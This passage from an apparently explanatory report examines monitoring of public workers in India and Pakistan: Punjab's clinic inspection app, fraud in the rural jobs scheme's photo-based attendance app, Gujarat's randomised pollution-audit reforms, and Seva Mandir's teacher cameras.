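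The province introduced the app in 18 randomly chosen districts and left 17 as controls. Enumerators then visited 850 clinics unannounced and checked whether an inspector had come in the previous month.

| Visit | App districts | Control districts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 (before the app) | 21.9% | 22.9% | −1.0 (5.5) |
| June 2012 | 51.9% | 25.5% | 26.4 (7.9) |
| October 2012 | 33.8% | 23.5% | 10.3 (7.9) |

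The app doubled the rate of inspections at first, but by October, four months later, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Adjusting for how the researchers had grouped districts before randomising them reduced the October gap between districts with and without the app to 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The decline between the two rounds was significant only at the 10% level, so it is likely but not certain that the effect faded. The experiment doesn't show why the inspectors eased off.

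More inspections did not clearly increase staff attendance. For doctors, the estimates range from about zero to a gain of 10 percentage points, depending on the method. The result is unclear partly because random assignment happened to produce unequal groups. Before the app was introduced, doctors were present at 41% of clinics in the app districts but only 24% in the control districts.

Punjab extended the app to every district even though it had no clear effect on attendance, and it was still in use in 2020. It had cost only $17,800 to set up and about $510 a month to run. Karnataka, by contrast, scrapped a system that had brought in more nurses.

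### Doctors with friends in politics

Punjab's average result may hide large differences between places. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence*, interviewed 150 senior health officials and inspectors. Of these, 40% said that someone powerful had pressed them or a colleague to spare a poorly performing employee or to arrange a posting. Politicians have reasons to help clinic staff, who can bring in votes from influential families and often help to draw up voter lists and supervise polling stations. Getting a doctor a comfortable post also shows voters that a politician has influence over the state. About a quarter of the doctors in the control districts said they knew their member of the provincial assembly personally, and these doctors were 18 percentage points less likely than others to be at work.

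The researchers divided constituencies into thirds by how competitive the 2008 election was. The 2013 draft called the least competitive third "captured", but the measure doesn't quite justify that word. It is the sum of the candidates' squared vote shares, so it rises as votes concentrate on fewer candidates. A tie between two candidates gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the least competitive third in Punjab began at 0.37, so the measure can count a very close race as uncompetitive if only two candidates ran. Callen and colleagues examine alternative measures in an appendix.

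The researchers then tested whether senior officials acted on the dashboard's data. The dashboard showed an inspector's report in red if it listed three or more of a clinic's employees, usually seven in total, as absent. Officials didn't know this rule. Clinics with exactly three people absent should have been much like those with two, apart from the colour, so the researchers compared their doctors' attendance two to three weeks later. The table shows the effects of the app and of the red flag on doctors' attendance, in percentage points.

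| Constituencies | Effect of the app | Effect of a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Most competitive third | 10.2 (6.3) | 35.9 (11.8) |
| Middle third | −5.9 (6.7) | 0.4 (16.5) |
| Least competitive third | −6.6 (6.0) | −8.7 (13.4) |
| All | −1.0 (4.3) | 17.7 (8.2) |

The red flags seem to have worked, unlike the video conferences in Karnataka. Health officials in Punjab thought the flags had led senior officials to reprimand the doctors in charge. Perhaps it is easier to telephone one doctor about one bad report than to act on a general scolding about attendance. But the flag results come from only 130 reports, and splitting these into thirds leaves very few in each. When the researchers included clinics with any number of absences, the average effect fell to 8 points and was no longer significant.

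The app's effect also differed significantly between the most and least competitive thirds. In the most competitive third, doctors who did not know their politician improved by 27 points. Too few connected doctors worked there to show whether they behaved differently.

Callen and colleagues suggest that a public dashboard might make absence among clinic staff politically damaging for politicians. Politicians in Punjab objected to making the dashboard public, so only officials saw it.

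### Failure or bargain

Karnataka may have chosen not to enforce its attendance rules in order to keep an unspoken bargain with its doctors, who accepted remote posts and modest salaries and in return didn't have to come in every day. On that view, docking their leave would have amounted to a pay cut, and officials were sensible to avoid it.

The bargain can't explain everything that the state left undone, some of which seems to reflect the ordinary failings of an overstretched office. A certificate for good attendance would not have driven any doctor away, yet none of the awards at the 2012 Doctors' Day were based on the readers' data. Nurses mostly preferred government jobs, so the state could have penalised them at less risk, but it did not. It had promised the employee who looked after each reader 500 rupees a month, less 50 rupees for every day the device was out of order. In the first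 year it paid everyone in full, and in the second it often paid late. The system once shut down because the state forgot to pay its phone bill, and the team also spent a month investigating a fire at an old people's home.

For doctors, the idea of a bargain fits much better. Officials openly defended their leniency and wrote part of it into the rules by raising the number of exempt days. But the doctors didn't keep their side of the bargain, even on these generous terms. Their supervisors expected them to attend 16 days a month, or about 54% of days, yet enumerators at the control clinics found them on only 31% of visits. Short working days may explain some of the difference, because a doctor who leaves at noon will be absent when enumerators visit in the afternoon. Nobody had written the bargain down, so nobody could hold a doctor to it, and patients couldn't know when to come.

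Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that the state require fewer days from doctors and then enforce the requirement. Some local supervisors already thought the official seven-day week unreasonable and blamed politicians for lengthening it to please voters. The proposal seems better than the rule Karnataka had, but the experiment didn't test whether doctors would accept it or leave.

Evidence from Punjab suggests that scarcity is not the only reason for leniency. Callen and colleagues compared clinics within five kilometres of a constituency boundary in the control districts. Doctors on the less competitive side were about 20 percentage points less likely to be at work, with a standard error of 8.5. Private hospitals are presumably about as attractive to doctors on both sides, and constituency boundaries mostly don't follow those of the health administration. Political protection could explain the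 gap, although politicians in close races may also try harder to make clinics work. Either way, a state that tolerates absence to keep scarce doctors may also be protecting doctors it could do without.

Karnataka is still trying to monitor its doctors. Hindustan Times' *Karnataka introduces night-time attendance system for govt staff via mobile app* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state announced a phone app to record government employees' attendance at night. Doctors at sub-district hospitals and primary health centres will use it first, and those absent from their posting without permission may face disciplinary action.

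## Records: photographs as proof of work in India's rural jobs scheme

Officials mostly chose not to act on the records of absence from the clinics in Udaipur and Karnataka. In India's rural jobs scheme, many of the records themselves were false. Supervisors had to photograph workers twice a day with a phone app, but some uploaded pictures of bushes, ceilings or old photographs, which the app accepted as proof of attendance.

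Nobody has tested this app in an experiment. The evidence comes from government documents, newspapers and groups that campaign for the workers. It can show how false records got through, but not what share of all records were false or whether the earlier paper registers were any better.

### From a phone to a wage

Until July 2026, the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act (MGNREGA) entitled rural households to 100 days of paid manual work a year. While a nurse can cheat a clinic by staying at home and keeping her salary, someone can cheat a scheme like this by claiming wages for people who never came to work and keeping or sharing the money.

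The government introduced the app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), in 2021 and made it mandatory in 2022. From January 2023 the requirement covered all works except those for individual beneficiaries. Mukherjee reported in *MGNREGA* that the minister in charge at the time defended such measures as a way to curb corruption, while workers were already protesting against the app.

A worksite supervisor, called a mate, uses an app to photograph the workers at the start and end of the day. The app stamps each picture with the time and place and uploads it, and officials can draw up the wage list the same day. Most mates are rural women, and a coalition of workers' groups complained in Counterview's *NREGA Sangharsh Morcha demands rollback of NMMS App, restoration of workers' rights* (2025) that mates had to own smartphones to do the job.

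The stamp shows when and where the phone took a picture, but not what is in it, so a photograph of last month's photograph gets a valid stamp if it is taken at the right place and time. In June 2024 a workers' union in Rajasthan, looking at photographs that officials could also have checked, found the same picture of a green bush attached to several attendance sheets. According to the Indian news site BOOM, the pictures had timestamps a few minutes apart, and someone had uploaded them almost simultaneously about four hours later. The union had also found pictures of cows and ceilings, and of the same five people at different sites.

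### What the ministry found

On 8 July 2025 the Ministry of Rural Development sent the states a circular describing at least seven kinds of misuse of the app, as reported in Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers*. The table lists them with the simplest way to notice each.

| Misuse | How someone could notice it |
|---|---|
| A picture unrelated to the work | Look at it |
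| An old photograph in place of a live scene | Look closely, or use software that tests for a live person |
| More or fewer people than the record shows | Count heads against the attendance sheet |
| Numbers of men and women that don't match | Count each against the attendance sheet |
| The same picture on several attendance sheets | Compare the sheets |
| Morning and afternoon pictures that don't match | Compare the two |
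| No afternoon picture | Let the software report what is missing |

Most of these need little skill and no visit to the worksite. The app blocked a day's attendance if the previous afternoon's picture was missing, but many users got round this by deleting and reinstalling the app.

The ministry told states to set up monitoring cells at state, district and block level (a block is a subdivision of a district) and staff them with existing employees. Chakradhar Buddha, a researcher at the advocacy group LibTech India, described the quotas in The Wire in 2025. Village councils had to check every photograph every day, blocks 20%, districts 10% and states 5%. Officials had to store the pictures for at least a year or until a *social audit*, a public review of the scheme's records.

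These quotas can catch false pictures only if staff with other duties actually look at their samples and report what they see. If they do, and the three higher offices draw their samples independently, the chance that at least one office looks at a false picture passed by the village council is 1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95), or about 32%. If someone uploads one such picture a day for six days, the chance that an office looks at at least one of them rises to about 90%.

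Buddha calls the task massive and points out that the ministry provided no extra staff, training or equipment. He is probably right about the block offices and about tribal areas in summer, where he says thousands of pictures arrive each day, but the average village has a lighter load. About 2 million worksites are active and 231,000 village councils are running works, according to an official statement in Prokerala's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026). At two pictures per site, that averages about 17 a day for each council.

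The larger problem is that the village councils, the only bodies required to look at every picture, also carry out the projects the pictures are meant to verify. A council that had invented workers would have no reason to report them.

### What 95% coverage measures

Three weeks after the circular, a member of parliament asked the Ministry of Rural Development about discrepancies in the app. The ministry's reply, *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025), said that 95.59% of attendance since April had been marked through the app and that no discrepancies between the app and the physical attendance sheets had been reported. A second reply in August, *National Mobile Monitoring Software* (2025), put the share at 95% and said that the app "boosts the credibility of attendance data". In its July letter to the states, the ministry had written that misuse had "undermined the credibility" of the system.

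The statement about discrepancies may be literally true. Where the app has replaced the paper register, no second record exists to compare it with. A supervisor who keeps both records can enter the same ten invented workers in each, so agreement between them is poor evidence that either is right.

The 95% figure is a measure of coverage, which is easy to confuse with accuracy. The ministry didn't define the figure, but presumably it means this:

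**coverage = attendance entries made through the app ÷ all attendance entries**

Accuracy would be something else:

**accuracy = true entries made through the app ÷ all entries made through the app**

Suppose there are three sites with ten names each. At the first, ten people are working and the mate photographs them. At the second, the mate uploads a photo of a bush. At the third, ten people are working, but the app fails and an official lets the mate use paper. Coverage is 20 out of 30, or 67%, and accuracy is 50%. An official who wanted to raise coverage would put pressure on the third site, where everyone is honest, and ignore the second. If the mate at the third site gave up and sent the workers home without recording them, coverage would rise to 100%.

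So coverage can rise while the monitoring regime gets worse. To measure accuracy, someone would have to visit a random sample of sites unannounced and count the people there. Researchers have used this kind of backcheck on pollution reports in Gujarat. The ministry did not mention such a count in either reply, or say how many photographs officials had rejected.

Journalists have tried something similar on a very small scale. Mehta (2026), in *'Surgical Strike On Rural Safety Net'*, describes a media investigation in the drought-hit Beed district of Maharashtra, where records showed thousands of people at work but reporters found nobody at the five sites they visited. The opposition Congress party publicised the findings and alleged that local politicians were pocketing the wages. Five sites in one district can't give a national rate, and the reporters may well have picked sites they already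 suspected.

### Exemptions move closer to the worksite

The ministry also told parliament that an official could exempt a site from the app in exceptional circumstances. The ministry had moved this power down from the district programme coordinator to the block level.

There is a good case for the change, because a mate whose upload fails needs an answer quickly, and a block officer is nearer and deals with fewer sites. But it also gives the power to many more officials, who are more likely to know the people asking. In Udaipur, local supervisors like these let exempt days accumulate until the fines had no effect.

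Exemptions seem to have mattered less here than in Udaipur. Less than 5% of attendance was recorded outside the app, and people could cheat without an exemption while the app accepted a picture of a bush. Exemptions could matter more as the app gets harder to fool.

### Workers who lost their wages

Under the July 2025 circular, a worker with only one photograph gets half a day's pay and a worker with none gets nothing. Buddha explains that pay previously depended on the amount of work completed. A woman who digs her full share of a pond can now lose half her wage because the afternoon upload failed. She doesn't hold the phone and can't easily find out whether the photograph arrived. In the clinics, the person facing the penalty could avoid it by turning up.

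Buddha reports that in the Nallamala forest, home to the Chenchu people, officials stopped offering work because they feared being liable for wages when the app failed. In July 2025 the ministry said that "no instance of loss of work or wages" had come to its notice. It pointed out that mates could take pictures offline and upload them later, and it counted only 95 complaints about the app on the central grievance portal, 47 of them from Bihar.

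Ninety-five complaints is a tiny number for a scheme with over 100 million active workers, but the count is a poor measure of how many lost wages. BOOM cites research showing that only a quarter of Indian women own a smartphone, and the scheme's workers are among the poorest people in the country. Buddha's evidence has weaknesses too, since LibTech campaigns on this issue and he gives no national estimate of lost wages. It seems safe to conclude that some honest workers lost pay and that the ministry had no good way of finding out how many.

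### Faces instead of group photographs

The government then added face authentication, which required the app to match each worker's face to a stored image. Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report, dates the change to March 2026. The check should have stopped photographs of bushes and cows from counting as attendance, but the government found that false attendance continued, partly because people held up photographs of the workers' faces.

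The new check also rejected workers who were present. In April 2026 Buddha and his colleague Venkateswarlu Kuruva described several cases in The Wire. In Karnataka's Raichur district, about 30 workers waited five hours at a worksite, and the app recorded only one of them in nearly 45 minutes of attempts. In Telangana, the app repeatedly failed to recognise one man until he put talcum powder on his face. Field accounts from Andhra Pradesh's Markapuram district suggest that 30–40% of workers there could not get their attendance properly registered.

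In another village, about 150 workers lost credit for their attendance because of app failures. When they asked local officials to correct the record, the officials demanded a lump sum. When a check often rejects honest people, anyone who can overrule it can demand money for doing so.

Kuruva and Buddha also write that only about 147 million of the 273 million registered workers had completed the required electronic identity check, and that this already excludes a large section of them from work. The gap between those figures probably overstates the harm, because many registered workers no longer take part. By LibTech's own count, only about 108 million were active in June 2026, fewer than had completed the check. Some active workers must have been among those who hadn't completed it, but these totals don't show how many.

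### A new law and a stricter app

On 1 July 2026 a new law, officially shortened to VB-G RAM G, replaced MGNREGA and raised the guarantee to 125 days a year. The Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2026), a government explainer, confirms that the NMMS and face authentication continue under the new law, with exceptions for technical and connectivity problems. The law also raises the limit on administrative spending from 6% to 9%, which could pay for some of the staff that the 2025 circular lacked. Aruna's *Tribal Stage Padayatra Against Face App for VB-G Ram G* (2026) reports that as the law came into force, tribal workers in Andhra Pradesh marched against the face app and demanded better phone coverage.

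The number of active workers on the rolls fell from 108.4 million to 105.7 million in the fortnight around the change, according to LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026). LibTech notes that earlier digital requirements coincided with similar falls, but does not claim that the checks caused this one. By late October the official count was 108.8 million. If both counts use the same definition, the total had recovered, though some of the people who dropped off the rolls in July may still be off them.

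Large-scale fraud continued under the new law. *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (webindia123, 2026) reports more than 200,000 duplicated photographs in one district in August. *Attacking poor's rights while invoking Lord Ram* (The New Indian Express, October 2026) describes a media report, again publicised by Congress, that people were marking attendance in bulk with an imitation of the official app.

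On 23 October the rural development minister launched a stricter version of the app, which checks whether the face belongs to a live person and whether someone has tampered with the phone. The change to what happens after the upload is probably more important. Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026) reports that software now flags suspicious or repeated pictures, and that the wage list and payment stay on hold until someone has verified the entries. If an official did nothing under the old system, a false record led to a payment, but now a flagged record is not paid until an official approves it. Unfortunately, the hold will also delay wages for any honest worker whose picture the software flags by mistake.

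The new version also lets elderly and disabled workers skip the face check, as can anyone when there is a technical fault. These exemptions are humane, and the earlier failures show why workers need them. But nurses in Udaipur learned to cause technical faults themselves, so the number of exemptions at each site will be worth watching. It is too early to judge the new app, which had not reached the state of Chhattisgarh by late October.

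According to an October 2026 report in the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia, wages will also depend on an electronic record of the work's measurements. This is closer to checking what the scheme is supposed to produce, but it still can't show who did the digging. In 2024, villagers in Bihar told BOOM that an excavator had dug their field the night before they were due to start. They said officials then photographed them at the site for the app, and none of them received any money. The faces, the location and the size of the hole could all have been genuine. Someone would have had to ask the villagers to discover the fraud, and social audits, which the new law still requires, can do that.

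## Auditors: pollution reports in Gujarat

False attendance photographs could persist in India's rural jobs scheme partly because nobody independent visited a random sample of worksites and counted the workers. In the western Indian state of Gujarat, researchers arranged this kind of check for factory pollution and found that auditors hired by the factories were inventing many of their readings. The same auditors became much more honest when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work. Gujarat later adopted part of this arrangement, but by 2019 it had not introduced the checks.

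### Auditors whom the polluters hired

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a 2019 brief from a charity that helped fund the later experiment, traces the audit system to this case. The Gujarat High Court ordered the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, kept its own inspectors but had too few staff to monitor about 20,000 plants.

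The formal rules were strict. Auditors had to visit each plant in three different seasons, measure its pollution and send the results to the plant and the Board. Each four-person team needed degrees in specified subjects and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

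Each plant chose its auditor, agreed the price and paid the bill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and plants, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants in the control group paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who took every sample and sent it to a laboratory would therefore have lost money at the usual price. Many presumably skipped some samples.

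The Board considered the reports useless and read them only as a formality. Industry sued to end the audits, arguing that the Board never followed them up, and lost. Yet it is very common for a company to choose and pay its own auditor. Financial audits work this way, and outside evaluators of AI models often depend on the developer in a similar way. Duflo and colleagues write that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

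### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the Board to study all 473 plants that had to submit this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then backchecked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not where one would happen. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter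 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Each backcheck gave evidence about the auditor as well as the plant, and each auditor made many visits. Even at a backcheck rate of one in five, an auditor who makes 15 visits has a 96% chance of at least one backcheck if the draws are independent (1 − 0.8¹⁵).

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they expected each to be weak without the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no supervision could simply keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. Backchecks would achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And a randomly assigned auditor still won't take samples if the fee doesn't cover them.

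Because the experiment tested the four changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have obtained useful estimates by testing each change separately. They do offer some weaker evidence about two of them.

During 2009, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell from season to season. When the accuracy bonus began at the start of 2010, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) relative to the control plants. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus made auditors more accurate. That may be right, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers had just shown auditors how they would have scored in the first year, and the number of audit firms working under the new rules had risen from 18 to 27.

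The bonus was also too small to cover the cost of honest auditing. Taking and analysing the samples cost around 20,000 rupees per audit, while the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. Auditors who did the work must have had another reason, probably fear of losing their place in the scheme or their certificate. The researchers had not threatened either penalty during the first year, but auditors could guess what the backchecks might be for.

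Duflo and colleagues also found what they call tentative evidence that backchecks mattered by themselves. Near the end of the experiment, they backchecked some control plants without warning the auditors. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck then reported more accurately at control plants, apparently because they realised that those might be checked too.

### Readings just under the limit

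The clearest signs that auditors invented readings came from suspended particulate matter, roughly dust and soot. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the backchecks found 59%. Auditors put 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where the backchecks found 19%.

The auditors seem to have written down a standard passing figure whether the plant was clean or dirty. They weren't just flattering their clients, because the backchecks found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who has not measured anything needs a number that will not attract attention. One slightly below the limit is ideal, since a very low reading might look suspicious.

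The table covers all the air and water pollutants the researchers compared. The figures for the new rules follow from the paper's regression estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the backcheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, and the new rules cut that share by about 80%. On balance, auditors had been hiding about two thirds of all breaches, and under the new rules they hid about one in seven. They still invented some readings. For particulates, they put 39% of readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

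One weakness of the estimate is that about 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure. Some claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, and others had closed or were willing to risk a penalty. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that submitted, the estimated reduction in false readings from the new rules fell from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

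The other weakness is that plants knew when the auditor was coming, while the backchecks were a surprise. A plant could switch on its filters for the day, and even an honest auditor would record a low reading. This may explain some of the 29 points, but not why so many readings fell just under the limit or how auditors could sell reports for less than the cost of the samples.

### The same firms, honest and dishonest

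In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm's readings under the two. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, even though the plants under the new rules were, if anything, cleaner.

This rules out several explanations. The lottery can't have produced the result by selecting more honest or more skilful firms, since these were the same firms. Higher fees didn't work simply by making firms financially secure enough to be honest, because a more secure firm could have been honest at all of its plants. Knowing they were part of a study doesn't explain the result either, since firms knew this at every plant. The firms evidently knew how to report a breach, so more training or stricter certificates would probably have changed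 little.

However, the comparison is between firms, and a firm could employ several teams. A manager might have sent careful people to the plants where a backcheck was likely and careless ones elsewhere. That would still be a response to the rules, but the individual auditors would not have changed. The evidence is also thinner when the researchers subtract each backcheck from the matching audit reading, because few plants had both. By this measure, the new rules removed nearly 70% of the understatement across all firms. Within the same firms, the estimated reduction is about half and isn't statistically significant.

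### Cleaner plants, mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with a standard error of 0.10. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

Biochemical oxygen demand indicates how much oxygen a factory's waste will use up in a river. At plants whose waste received no further treatment elsewhere, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, a substantial reduction that would still leave the average plant at about five times the limit. So it is not surprising that the share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, an increase that could be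 due to chance.

The reductions came almost entirely from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings. A few control plants with extremely high pollution strongly influence the average, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because these plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. That seems reasonable, but the size of the benefit then depends heavily on a few factories.

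The Board's penalties help explain the pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the Board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in under 10% of cases. When they found one at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

Unlike the health officials in Karnataka, the Gujarat Board used its penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or power of about one plant in ten. But it lacked audits it could trust, so better information could help much more there than in Karnataka.

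Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years is a short test and that the backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Letting inspectors choose where to go

A second experiment, which ran at the same time with the Board's own inspectors, suggests that regulators should leave some room for judgement, even though the audit results seem to favour minimising it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants and required the Board to allocate the extra visits by lottery. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

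The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the Board chose for itself. When inspectors chose where to go, they concentrated heavily on the plants they suspected. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the Board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. If 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters, twenty random inspections will find about two of them, but an official who inspects twenty suspected plants and is right only a quarter of the time will find five. Since the Board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, many of the random visits had little chance of leading to such a penalty.

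The researchers modelled how the Board picked its targets and estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a simulation, not a direct comparison between groups of plants. The model assumes that the regulator chooses inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. Where officials want to protect someone, their freedom to choose would let them avoid inspecting the worst plants.

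Inspectors in Gujarat had discretion over where to look for violations, whereas the discretion that undid the nurse programme in Udaipur let supervisors excuse breaches a clock had already recorded. Random selection is still useful because it stops auditors from predicting a backcheck and gives an unbiased estimate of how common violations are. But it is an inefficient way to find the worst polluters if the regulator already has some idea who they are. The Board had only a fairly poor idea of who they were, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Honest audits could supply some of the information the Board lacked.

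### The part of the reform that Gujarat left out

The Board's leadership approved a new audit scheme in 2012. According to 3ie, a lottery would assign auditors to plants, auditors would receive a predetermined fee, and academic experts would recheck their work. The approved changes did not include the bonus for accuracy. Because a court order required the audits, the Board also needed the High Court's permission, and the scheme took effect only in January 2015.

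The Board built the lottery and the fixed fees into its online compliance software. Four years later, it had not begun the independent backchecks. Its own officials reviewed the auditors' reports, and several told 3ie that on-site checks were "in the pipeline". A former official said the Board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

None of the officials said why backchecks were impracticable. 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of the existing auditors. The departure of Hardik Shah, a senior administrator at the Board and one of the study's investigators, may have mattered too. He had promoted the reform through several changes of leadership but left around the time it took effect. Backchecks also need people, laboratories and a new budget every year, whereas software can run a lottery cheaply once it is written.

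Nobody has tested whether the lottery and the fixed fee work without backchecks. They should help somewhat, since a plant can no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report or reward a lenient one with next year's contract. But an auditor on a fixed fee can still save about 20,000 rupees by skipping the samples and inventing results, and the safest number to invent is one just under the limit. An official checking the report from an office could spot a missing page or an impossible value, but probably not a plausible invented reading.

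There seems to be no public evidence that Gujarat has started backchecks since 2019. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports only that the state acted on the study and changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest. India's main government think tank recommended the reform, and regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations about their own versions. As of 2019, neither state had changed anything, and plants there still certified their own compliance.

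### A national lottery with a side door

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August, creating a profession of registered auditors to supplement government inspectors. The table compares the rules with the earlier arrangements.

| | Gujarat before | Experiment | Gujarat from 2015 | National rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery, but companies can also assign audits |
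| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | Fixed, from a central pool | Fixed in advance | Left to later guidelines |
| Backchecks | None | 20% of readings | Approved, but not begun by 2019 | Not required |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year | Not adopted | Not mentioned |

Rule 13 adopts random assignment in a single sentence. But the list of auditors' duties includes audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company that runs the plant. Perhaps random assignment is meant for audits that the government orders, while companies may choose their own auditors for voluntary ones. Mongabay India interprets the rules as letting industries hire auditors to check their own compliance. If regulators accept those reports as proof of compliance, companies will be able to choose lenient auditors again.

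The rules prohibit an auditor from being related to the plant's owner, having a financial interest in the plant, accepting gifts from it or auditing its own earlier work. These prohibitions are sensible, but they don't address the hope of being hired again, which seems to have corrupted the Gujarat audits.

The rules don't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements, though the government agency that must monitor the auditors' performance could choose to do so. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails, provided there are written reasons and a senior officer approves. This could expose false audits if officials took their own measurements, but it could also let an official overrule an accurate report that embarrassed a well-connected company. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis on the Indian legal blog Law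 and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in how authority is allocated could damage the auditors' credibility.

Much depends on guidelines that are still to come. In March 2026 the ministry gave the job of certifying, registering and monitoring auditors to the National Productivity Council. The Week's *National Productivity Council to act as designated agency for environment audit* (2026) describes the council as an autonomous body under the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, which is a slightly awkward position for a body that oversees polluters' auditors. The council once put draft guidelines online by accident, and its *Corrigendum* told everyone to disregard them. After its appointment, the council was still announcing that application forms for auditors would be available soon. In December 2026 India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026) was advising businesses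 on how to prepare.

Accurate audits also need a regulator that acts on them, as Gujarat's did with the dirtiest plants. In March 2025 the government told parliament that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts in India's state pollution control boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the board in Bihar, told Mongabay India that the boards often have to rely on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation, which can delay or prevent enforcement.

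## What distinguishes monitoring that lasted

The best evidence that monitoring can last comes from Seva Mandir, the charity that ran the nurses' time clocks in Udaipur. It gave cameras to teachers in its own village schools in September 2003, and four years later those teachers still came to work more often than their colleagues without cameras. Other regimes have worked in tuberculosis clinics, farm offices and village road projects. But researchers followed most of them for about a year or less, and some regimes that failed also seemed to work for that long.

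### Four years of photographs

Seva Mandir ran about 150 schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher stayed away. In August 2003, schools were closed on 44% of visits. The charity randomly chose 60 schools to receive cameras and 60 to serve as controls. When the programme began, 57 of the camera schools and 56 of the controls were still open. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as valid if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

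The valid days determined the teacher's pay, by a formula that Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, give as follows:

**monthly pay = 500 rupees + 50 rupees × (valid days above 10)**

Teachers in the control group earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Teachers with a camera earned 1,000 rupees for 20 days of work and up to 1,300 rupees for a full month. Above the ten-day threshold, they lost 50 rupees for each day they missed, so the scheme avoided the sudden large deduction in the Udaipur nurses' rule.

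Over the next 30 months, unannounced visits found teachers absent 21% of the time in camera schools and 42% in control schools. The gap did not shrink: it was 20 percentage points in the first months and 23 in the last period. When present, teachers in camera schools were as likely to be teaching as those in control schools. Test scores in camera schools were 0.17 standard deviations higher after a year, and 26% of their pupils moved on to government schools, compared with 16% in control schools.

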